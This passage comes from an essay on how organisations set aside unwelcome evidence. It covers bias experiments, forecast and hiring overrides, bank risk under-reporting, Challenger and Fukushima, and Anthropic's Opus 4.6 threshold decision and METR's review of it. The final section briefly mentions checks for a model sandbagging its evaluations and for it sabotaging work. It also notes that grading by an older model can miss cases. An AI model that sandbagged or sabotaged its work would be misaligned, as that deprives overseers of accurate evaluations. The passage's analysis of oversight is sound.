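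The researchers labelled the schools "A" and "B" for some councillors, and "public" and "private" for others. They ran a parallel experiment on road maintenance. With neutral labels, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever they thought of privatisation. With political labels, 84–98% answered correctly when the figures agreed with their views, but only 38–61% did when the figures most contradicted them. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar bias on schools but not on roads.

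A likely explanation is that people stopped at the raw count when it gave the answer they preferred, and worked out the percentages when it did not. The experiment recorded only their answers, so it can't confirm this.

Baekgaard and his co-authors expected more evidence to reduce the bias, but in a further experiment it helped only the councillors who already liked the answer. The councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation provider using one, three or five rows of figures, all pointing the same way with about the same strength. The reported regression implies that when the private provider did better, the strongest supporters of private provision improved from 77% correct with one row to 92% with five, while the strongest supporters of public provision went from 50% to 42%.

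This result is tentative because the increase in bias was significant only with five rows and only when the private provider did better, and the citizens showed no clear increase. Still, it gives a safety team little reason to expect that more results of the same kind will persuade a reluctant executive.

### More money for one's own choice

The councillors had opinions about public services, but they had not chosen the schools in the table. An AI executive has often already approved the project that an evaluation threatens. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) studied this situation with 240 business students, who played a manager dividing a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions would get the first round of funding, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then read that the division had since done well or badly, and decided how much of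 a further $20 million to give it.

Students who had made the choice themselves and saw it fail gave the division about $13 million on average, compared with about $8 million to $9.5 million in the other three conditions. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

Later replications only partly support the effect of personal responsibility. In the replication atlas kept by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, the entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a failed replication from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered study. The effect is therefore less certain than the bias in quality ratings, and these results do not justify assuming that managers always spend more on their failures.

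Escalation, where it occurs, is most relevant to disappointing capability metrics. If a company's new model scores lower than the company promised, its leaders may put more money into the same approach because they chose it.

### When distrust is rational

A person can distrust an unwelcome result without being biased. If they have good grounds for a belief and one study contradicts it, that study is more likely than usual to be wrong.

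The test from the earlier calculation illustrates this. It flagged 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, and 10% of models were dangerous. A test would have these rates if it had a 50% chance of being good (right about 90% of both dangerous and safe models) and a 50% chance of being worthless (flagging half of all models at random). After a flag, the probability that the test is good falls from 50% to 26%. After a clean result, it rises to 62%. An unbiased developer would therefore trust the same test less after a flag, much as the students thought less of the studies they disagreed with.

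But the developer still has to raise its estimate of the danger after a flag. The 21% probability already allows for the chance that the test is worthless. A developer that accepts this figure, then lowers it because the surprising flag makes the test look unreliable, counts the same doubt twice. To justify lowering the figure, it needs to find a fault it had not already allowed for.

The 1979 ratings therefore don't prove bias, since each side could have had reasons for its view. The saliva test doesn't prove it either. Most students could reasonably expect to be healthy, so the bad news was surprising as well as unwelcome.

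The Danish experiments separate the two explanations better. The councillors had to say which provider did better in a table of figures they knew were invented. Their experience of real schools can justify doubting that the figures are typical, but it was irrelevant to this question and so can't excuse misreading the table. They could usually answer correctly when the providers had placebo labels.

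Staw varied who had made the first choice while keeping the later results the same. Students who chose a division gave it more money after failure than after success. They might have had more faith in it than students who inherited it, which could explain why they kept supporting it after a failure, but does not easily explain why they gave it more than after a success.

Researchers can also measure people's prior beliefs and calculate how much new evidence should change them. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reports what 1,096 psychologists believed about well-known findings before and after large projects re-tested them. The psychologists moved substantially towards the new evidence, though less than a Bayesian model implied they should if they trusted that evidence. They did not become more critical of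 replications that went against their beliefs.

This is the best evidence here that professionals can accept unwelcome results. It may not carry over to AI evaluations, because the psychologists had no product to launch and a sceptic can find less to object to in large replications with methods published in advance than in a small test with a questionable grader.

### Remedies that experiments have tested

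*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reused the death-penalty materials to compare two kinds of instruction. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) gives the wording. One group was told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. Another group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

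The group told to be fair was as biased as the students in the original experiment. The group that considered the opposite did not favour the studies it agreed with, and its views did not become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Lord and colleagues had 150 participants across the two experiments.

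Stafford concludes that people wanted the truth but failed to imagine how else the evidence might have looked. If so, before re-examining a grader, a safety committee could simply ask itself whether it would have done so if the model had passed. But the students had little to lose by answering honestly, while a committee facing a launch date may have a great deal to lose.

Tests outside the student laboratory have mixed results. In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) studied anchoring, the tendency for an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, among 1,221 British public managers and employees. For example, a worker's rating from last year may influence this year's rating regardless of performance. Asking people for two reasons why the initial number was inappropriate reduced the effect, though the benefit seemed to depend on the context. Anchoring doesn't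 require anyone to want a particular answer, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people treat unwelcome safety results.

Zenker and colleagues (2016) tested a related technique, giving reasons for and against, on Swedish judges who were assessing whether a witness's past conviction made him less credible. The technique helped the professional judges slightly but had a negative effect on 372 lay judges.

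Requiring people to justify their judgments can make matters worse. Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their political attitudes and less on the information in front of them. Having to give reasons may have led them to defend an answer they already preferred. Requiring executives to write down why they rejected a warning will create a useful record, but on this evidence it won't necessarily improve the decision.

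A different remedy is to set the standard before anyone knows whom it will favour. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked participants to assess a man or a woman for a job such as police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants decided that the job required whichever qualifications the man had, rather than inventing strengths for him. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

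A developer can do something similar when it makes a "holistic judgment" on several tests. If one test is reassuring and another is alarming, it can decide afterwards that the reassuring test was always more important. Setting the weights in advance removes that freedom, as clinical-trial registration does in medicine. However, the hiring experiment involved qualifications that everyone could read easily. A developer may discover after testing that a grader is broken, and a commitment made in advance does not cover that case.

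In one laboratory comparison, the most effective ways to reduce escalation included setting a minimum target that would trigger a change of policy if missed, judging managers on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out, and making a bad outcome less threatening to them. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested two earlier recommendations in a working organisation. They found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first one, but none for making failure less threatening. Giving the later decision to someone else would be difficult for an AI company, because the executive who approved a model's development often approves its release too.

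Training may also help. In a field experiment, 290 graduate students played a game designed to reduce confirmation bias, some before and some after they worked through a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those who had already played the game were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted the case's initial hypothesis. The students did not know that the case was a test of the training, so the result is more convincing than one from a quiz given straight after a lesson. But the experiment measured only one decision, in a written exercise.

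### From students to organisations

In most of these experiments, one person answered a single question and faced no consequences for getting it wrong. Release decisions involve groups of specialists who discuss the evidence, know one another and will meet again to decide on the next model. They also have far more at stake, including their jobs, their shares in the company and the safety of other people. It isn't obvious whether these differences make people more or less likely to dismiss evidence they do not want.

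Deciding in groups does not seem to solve the problem. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) reports a role-play with 183 people in which both individuals and groups escalated their commitment. A group may include someone who notices the double standard, but it may also have more members who can think of objections to the test.

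People can learn from repeated failure if they see it. In a laboratory experiment, 100 business students made a series of investments. They escalated their commitment at first but later withdrew, and they escalated less when they had other investments to choose from. A company that overrides safety warnings gets much poorer feedback, because most of its overrides will look harmless.

Experiments on how people read evidence also leave out cases where decision-makers accept a warning and go ahead anyway. In a role-play described in Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977), groups acted as the board of a drug company that was selling a dangerous drug called Panalba. None of the 57 control groups agreed to withdraw it, and 79% took active steps to stop its removal from the market. When Armstrong put that decision to people in a questionnaire, 97% called it irresponsible. The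 players were told that the drug was dangerous, so they had no need to find fault with the evidence. Considering the opposite result might not have changed their decision, because they had already accepted the warning.

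## Other industries: records of everyday overrides and inquiries into failures

Experiments can show that people judge evidence partly by whether they like it, but not how often working managers override a measurement or how those decisions turn out. Some companies' records show both. Planners log the sales forecasts they change, recruiters log the applicants they hire against a test's advice, and banks publish how often their losses exceed their own estimates. Much less is at stake in any one of these decisions than in the release of a dangerous AI model, but the records include the overrides that went well.

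### Changing a sales forecast

Manufacturers and retailers usually forecast demand with software, and their staff then change the figures they think are wrong. A planner may know about a promotion next month that isn't reflected in the past sales the software uses. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with the sales that followed, to see whether the software or the planners had been closer. In three of the four companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average.

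*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the companies as a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. The food manufacturer's staff changed 91% of their forecasts. The retailer's staff changed about 8%, perhaps because they had 26,000 to make each week.

The benefit depended heavily on the direction of the change. An earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives the errors before and after, as a percentage of actual sales:

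| Change made by staff | Mean error, software | Mean error, after change | Median error, software | Median error, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward (4,013 forecasts) | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward (3,392) | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward (3,049) | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward (2,409) | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

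The manufacturers' staff cut the mean error by 20 points when they lowered a forecast. When they raised one, the median error fell slightly, but a minority of very bad changes pushed the mean up by more than 10 points. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

Overall, the manufacturers' changes reduced the mean error by only 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin write that a ban on upward changes would have raised this gain to more than 20 points. From the figures in the table, this appears to be the average gain on the downward changes alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that staff changed, including those whose upward changes a ban would have cancelled, the gain is about 9 points, still two and a half times what the companies achieved.

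Large changes were also more likely than small ones to be in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward changes the figures were 79% and 63%. A planner who makes a large change will have to answer for it if it goes wrong, and so probably has a specific reason, such as a cancelled order. Many of the small changes seem to have been tweaks that showed the planner had looked at the forecast.

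The retailer's upward changes doubled the mean error, but its staff were often estimating the stock needed to avoid running out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. Using the higher figure can be sensible when running out costs more than overstocking, just as a developer may sensibly hold back a model that is probably safe. The retailer's mistake was to call both figures a "forecast" without working out what risk of running out it would accept. This would have misled a manager who read the higher figure as expected sales, and an AI company could cause the same confusion by reporting a precautionary estimate as its best guess.

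Later evidence is slightly less favourable to overrides. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that overrides typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a talk on the same data, reported that planners used relevant information poorly and appeared to respond to irrelevant factors. Companies rarely learn which reasons for overriding a forecast are good ones. In the 2007 article's survey, 69% of respondents claimed to record the reasons for each change, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did this effectively.

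### Hiring against a test

Overrides of hiring tests are harder to judge than changes to sales forecasts, because a recruiter who rejects an applicant usually never learns how that person would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, addressed this problem by comparing recruiters with each other. They studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

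The test was informative. After a site introduced it, new workers stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every pair of applicants in which a recruiter hired a yellow but not a green, or a red but not a green or yellow. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the recruiter could have made with the same applicants. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A recruiter who hires one green and one yellow passes over two greens for that yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 33%. The average in the data was 22%.

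Among 445 recruiters, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers whose job tenures were 6–7% shorter, even when the recruiters worked at the same site and chose from similar applicants. This suggests that recruiters did not make exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, because such exceptions should have led to better hires. Testing also lengthened tenure less where exceptions were more common, by about 25% at a site with an average exception rate but only about 9% at a site with a rate one standard deviation higher.

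The researchers also looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had lost out to a red applicant stayed roughly 12–14% longer than the red applicant. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference too small to be sure of. Where the firms measured output per hour, the exceptions brought no clear gain, so recruiters don't seem to have been giving up longer stays to get faster workers.

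Recruiters who made many exceptions did worse on average, but a few of their exceptions could still have been good. The researchers also did not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions were cases where a green applicant had turned the job down. However, the pattern held where there were enough green applicants to fill every vacancy.

The hiring test and the clinical formulas were based on known outcomes, which dangerous-capability evaluations lack, so an AI safety committee has a better excuse than these recruiters for overruling a test. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's private knowledge may be more useful in skilled and complex work. But the recruiters presumably thought they had such knowledge too, and those who overruled the test most often were, on average, wrong to do so.

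### Banks that measure their own risk

Unlike recruiters and planners, who override a number produced by someone else's software, a bank can influence the number itself. Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trading over a set period. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $100 million at 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. Regulators use VaR to set how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold. The bank calculates VaR with its own model, and a lower figure lets it hold less capital.

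Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, checked these reports by counting overshoots, the days on which losses exceeded the reported VaR, at 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. The count is a good test of honesty because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still average one overshoot in 100 days.

With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce an average of 0.63 overshoots a quarter. The banks' overall average was close to this, at 0.54 across 497 quarterly reports, but it varied widely over time. In the calm years from 2002 to 2006, the banks overstated their risk and averaged 0.09. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they understated it and averaged 1.52. Afterwards the average fell to 0.15.

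A sudden crisis could cause overshoots even at a bank that estimated its risk honestly, so the researchers compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more overshoots in the next quarter, more than twice the usual number. Banks tended to understate their risk when they had the least capital to cover an accurate estimate.

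The researchers ran a second test using a rule about past overshoots. Regulators put a bank under closer scrutiny, and can make it hold more capital, once it has had five overshoots in a year. A bank with four therefore has a strong reason to be careful, while a bank with five already faces many of the consequences. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many overshoots in the following quarter as banks just below it. Any slight difference in the quality of their models is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

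The banks may have done this through their choice of assumptions. VaR should rise when markets have recently been volatile, and Begley and colleagues found that it rose less at banks with little capital. If so, nobody had to reject an unwelcome result, because lenient assumptions had already prevented it. An AI developer has similar freedom when it chooses how hard to elicit a capability or which grader to use, and an outsider who looked only for rejected warnings would not notice if the developer used that freedom to avoid an unwelcome result.

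### The London Whale

In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, changed its VaR model during a dispute about a limit. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is the fullest account. The subcommittee collected nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, although several former employees in London refused to be interviewed.

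The bank's Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also held a large portfolio of synthetic credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely investors think companies are to default. Other traders nicknamed one of the London team "the London Whale" because his trades were big enough to move the market.

The bank set its internal limits using a one-day VaR at 95% confidence, which it expected its losses to exceed on one trading day in 20. The limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank. In mid-January 2012 the derivatives portfolio pushed the office over its limit and helped push the whole bank over its own for four days in a row. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million, and nobody made the traders reduce their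 positions. The increase was to last until the end of the month, when the office expected to have a new VaR model.

Staff in the office had argued for months that the old model overstated the portfolio's risk. An analyst in the same office built the replacement, and the bank approved it in late January while the office was still over its limit. The office's VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, well below the limit. The traders then bought much more, and by the end of March the portfolio's net size was $157 billion, about three times its size at the start of the year.

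The new model had faults that careful testing would probably have caught. The bank's own investigation found that someone had to copy data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. One formula also divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved each movement and made the market look much less volatile than it was. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

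Besides its VaR limits, the portfolio breached limits on its sensitivity to credit markets, in one case by more than 1,000%, and on its losses in simulated crises. In the first four months of 2012 the office breached its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times. In February another metric, the comprehensive risk measure, estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in an extremely bad year. A senior risk manager dismissed this figure as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

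When newspapers reported the trades in April 2012, Dimon called the affair a "tempest in a teapot". The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

JPMorgan held that breaching a limit should prompt a discussion of the position but did not automatically oblige anyone to sell. This is a reasonable way to use an imperfect measurement, and OpenAI's "holistic judgment" rests on a similar idea. But the discussion at JPMorgan was mostly about the limit and the model, and the position that had caused the breach kept growing.

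The staff's complaint about the old model may also have been partly right, but a flaw in that model would not have shown that the portfolio was safe. Several other measures, which worked differently, also indicated high risk. To dismiss them all, the bank needed to show a separate fault in each or an error common to all of them, and it had done neither. It also tested the complaint by adopting a model from the office that stood to gain from a lower number, when that office needed one most.

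Both VaR figures were far below the eventual loss. VaR estimates the loss on an ordinary bad day, and this portfolio lost money over months because it was too large to sell without moving the price. The old model was useful mainly because it would have forced the traders to stop buying, or their managers to explain why not. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate breaches of risk limits and any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. The second recommendation would suit AI evaluations, since a change of grader or threshold that allows a model awaiting release to pass deserves more checking than one that affects no decision.

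### Challenger

Unlike the JPMorgan traders, who had too many measurements to dismiss, the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 had too few. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, and worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, because rubber stiffens in the cold. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past a seal. The forecast for the morning of the launch was close to freezing, and in a conference call the evening before, the engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

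NASA's managers challenged the evidence. They had a point, because gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and the engineers had no firm figure for the temperature at which the seals would fail. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

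Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and they had data from too few cold launches to do so.

Better use of the existing data would have helped them. The discussion focused on the flights with damaged seals, and among those, temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission later added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300.

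The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated in 1989 that a launch at 31°F had about a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure, against about 2% at 60°F. On those figures, waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced the risk by 11 percentage points, so waiting was the better choice if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as a delay. The 13% is very uncertain because it extrapolates more than 20 degrees below the coldest previous launch, but it would have to be far too high for the launch to have made sense.

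### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Unlike Thiokol's managers, who had to decide that night, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had years. In 2002 a Japanese government body warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this warning to estimate that a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could reach 15.7 metres. The company had been planning for 5.7 metres, and the reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

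A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method behind the tsunami height estimate. This was a fair question, since experts disagreed about the method. But TEPCO kept the plant running in the meantime and added no temporary protection against a wave of that size. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of roughly the estimated height flooded the site, and three reactors melted down.

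Japanese courts have disagreed about how strong the warning was. Criminal courts acquitted TEPCO's former executives because they found the 2002 assessment not reliable enough to require shutting the plant, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2025. In a shareholders' lawsuit in 2022, a Tokyo court found the assessment credible, held that the executives should have taken quicker measures such as making the buildings watertight, and ordered four of them to pay more than 13 trillion yen. A higher court reversed that judgment in 2025.

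Part of this disagreement is about how TEPCO should have responded to the warning. A 15.7-metre estimate that might be wrong was perhaps too weak to justify closing a power station, but watertight doors and higher backup generators cost much less, so TEPCO could have justified them with much less certainty. It could have both commissioned the study and fitted the doors. An AI developer that wants better evidence about a flagged model can often take a similar middle course, such as limiting who can use the model until the new tests are finished.

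### Gradual acceptance or deliberate risk

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the *Challenger* decision in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She first suspected that managers under pressure had broken safety rules, but concluded that they had mostly followed them. Engineers first saw a damaged O-ring in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any damage, so they investigated, found an explanation and decided that the remaining margin was enough. When worse damage appeared, they went through the same steps and accepted that too. People who repeatedly see a fault without an accident come to treat it as normal, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. By 1986 the engineers were warning about a problem that they and the rest of the organisation had formally accepted many times.

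Each safe flight was only weak evidence that the seals would hold. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. By the formula for tests with no failures, that record is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 12% per flight, at 95% confidence. The earlier flights also provided little evidence about the risk of launching in freezing weather.

Other accounts give more weight to deliberate choice. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described how JPMorgan staff had manipulated risk models to make the risk look smaller. In these accounts, the decision-makers understood the warning reasonably well and had something to gain by setting it aside.

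If people override warnings because they have grown used to them, they should do so more often as their record of harmless overrides gets longer, whatever they stand to gain. If they are taking risks deliberately, overrides should rise and fall with the reward. The bank data fit the second pattern, since under-reporting increased when capital was short and jumped at the threshold where the incentives changed. The sales forecasts fit neither pattern well. The planners gained little from being wrong, and Fildes and Goodwin think most of them were simply too optimistic.

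Both explanations can apply to a single case. JPMorgan's analysts may have sincerely believed that the old model overstated risk, and the office may still have rushed the new one through because it needed the lower figure. Vaughan's account is probably the better explanation of why NASA kept flying with damaged seals for years, and the commission's of why Thiokol changed its advice in half an hour. The two explanations call for different remedies. Fines would do little to change the judgment of engineers who sincerely think a fault is normal, but a newcomer who asks why anyone accepted it might help. NASA's later procedure for formal dissent gives that person a way to raise the question. A newcomer's question is unlikely to sway people who already know the risk and profit from it.

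### Why warnings look clearer afterwards

Investigators know the outcome, and this changes how they read the evidence. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who learned the outcome rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Kamin and Rachlinski found in 1995 that this can affect judgments of blame. They asked one group to judge in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. They told another group that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, and a majority called the city negligent.

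Hindsight also makes some estimates look more predictive than they were. JPMorgan's $6.3 billion estimate was close to the $6.2 billion loss, but it was meant to show the loss in a one-in-a-thousand year and was not a forecast for 2012. TEPCO's engineers assumed a much smaller earthquake than the one that struck, so their 15.7-metre estimate was close partly by luck. Both estimates deserved attention at the time because they showed that a very large loss was possible, and their closeness to the actual outcomes adds little to that reason.

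Inquiries also mislead because governments hold them only after disasters. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 AI models were dangerous, and the weak test flagged 340 models. Suppose managers ignore the test and release all 1,000, and every dangerous model leads to a disaster and an inquiry. In 70 of the 100 inquiries, investigators will find an ignored flag, and they will correctly report that most disasters followed a warning. The other 270 flags were false alarms, which no inquiry will examine, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that most warnings are followed by a disaster.

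The problem grows with the number of measurements. If a company runs five worthless tests, each of which flags models at random 30% of the time, 83% of its disasters will have at least one warning on file. The size of some of JPMorgan's 330 breaches is probably damning, but we can't tell how much the total meant without knowing how often other trading desks breached their limits and lost nothing.

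Routine records avoid much of this, because the researchers count every override the same way, whatever its outcome. An inquiry into the manufacturers' worst forecasts would have found many planners who had overruled the software, and it might well have recommended that they stop. The full record shows that their downward changes were very useful. Routine records can also reveal harm from decisions that are individually too minor to prompt an inquiry. No one would have investigated a single bad hire, but the pattern across 445 recruiters shows that frequent exceptions did harm.

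But such records exist only where decisions are frequent and results arrive quickly. A bank knows within a day whether its losses exceeded its VaR, and a call centre knows within months whether a new worker has stayed. The records are little help in judging decisions about rare disasters. In 2002 the Japanese government body put the chance of a tsunami-producing earthquake along any particular stretch of the trench at about 6% over 30 years. If that was right, a company that put off protecting one site for three years had less than a 1% chance of being hit in that time. More than 100 companies could have made the same decision as TEPCO and recorded it as a success before a tsunami hit one of them.

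## AI developers' threshold decisions when the tests no longer settle the question

A mistaken decision about dangerous AI capabilities, like TEPCO's, may look harmless for years, so outsiders have to judge it on the reasoning behind it. AI developers publish more of their reasoning than most companies do. They release a system card with each model, before anyone knows how the decision will turn out, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover its models together. The best-documented case is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when most of the tests for one of its thresholds were no longer informative.

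### Claude Opus 4.6 and the entry-level researcher

AI models that do AI research could speed up the creation of stronger models until people can no longer check each one properly. Anthropic's policy therefore had a threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic associated the threshold with AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), one step above the level at which it released Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also committed to argue in writing, for any model past the threshold, that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

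Anthropic had tried to rule the capability out with automated tasks. The system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, listed examples such as training a language model, forecasting from time series and writing a compiler. A model that can't do these tasks almost certainly can't replace a researcher, but a model that can do them might still fail at a months-long job with vague instructions. The tasks could therefore rule the capability out only while models failed them, and Anthropic conceded in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of them.

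One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy calculation on an AI chip. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster, more than double the speedup it achieved with Anthropic's standard scaffold. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical forum post, compares this with the task's threshold of 100 times and with a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic equated with about 40 hours of expert work. The result shows that tests with the standard scaffold had greatly understated the model's ability on this task, and might have done so on others. It doesn't show that the model could do a researcher's job, since improving a single program with a clear score suits a model unusually well.

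The company also checked for sandbagging. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, which quotes the card at length, reports that Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each one. A researcher then looked at the transcripts it marked as suspicious. This catches false alarms without taking much of the researcher's time, but it can't catch a transcript that the older model wrongly cleared.

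With the tests saturated, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven of the 16 chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic contacted those five again and explained in the card that they had "either been forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. The staff did find the model useful. The card's figures for their productivity gains, quoted in the newsletter *Special edition* (lifearchitect, 2026), ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

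Anthropic still took one of the precautions its policy required for a model past the threshold. It published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised in the Opus 4.5 card to do for all future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5. The report came out on 10 February, a few days after the launch, so it could inform outsiders but not help them object beforehand. Even so, less depended on the survey because Anthropic published the report.

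Mowshowitz also wrote that Anthropic was probably right to release the model at ASL-3, but that its system for making the decision had broken down. He added that every other developer's system was worse.

### Who was asked twice

METR examined the survey when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is the fullest public account of what the staff were asked, because Anthropic gave METR the questions and a summary of the follow-ups.

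METR found that one of the five people did not directly answer the key question, even when asked a second time. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if that is true, a missing answer should not be counted as a "no". METR thought an accurate summary would be that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) classed the miscount as a significant issue.

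Anthropic responded by preparing to revise its report, so METR published two versions of the review in May 2026, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that assumed the expected changes. Anthropic was expected to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered, and to describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest". In the updated version, METR dropped its objections on those two points and kept all the others.

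The follow-up resembles re-running only the flagged results. Anthropic had good reason to ask again, since an answer based on a misreading of the question is worthless. But some of the eleven who said "unlikely" could also have misread the question, for example by imagining a harder threshold than the real one, and Anthropic did not report following up with them. METR considered this a minor issue. It worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

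METR was more critical of the answer options. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. In the earlier example, where a harmful release was five times as bad as a needless delay, a 17% chance of danger was enough to justify holding back. A survey that can't distinguish 1% from 49% can't show whether a model's risk is above or below such a threshold. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in a percentage.

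The form may also have encouraged low answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and staff read in its first sentence that their answers were a main input to the decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording and more participants. Even if fifteen randomly chosen researchers all answer "no", up to about 18% of all the researchers could still disagree, by the earlier formula for trials with no successes. Nothing METR published suggests that the 16 were a random sample.

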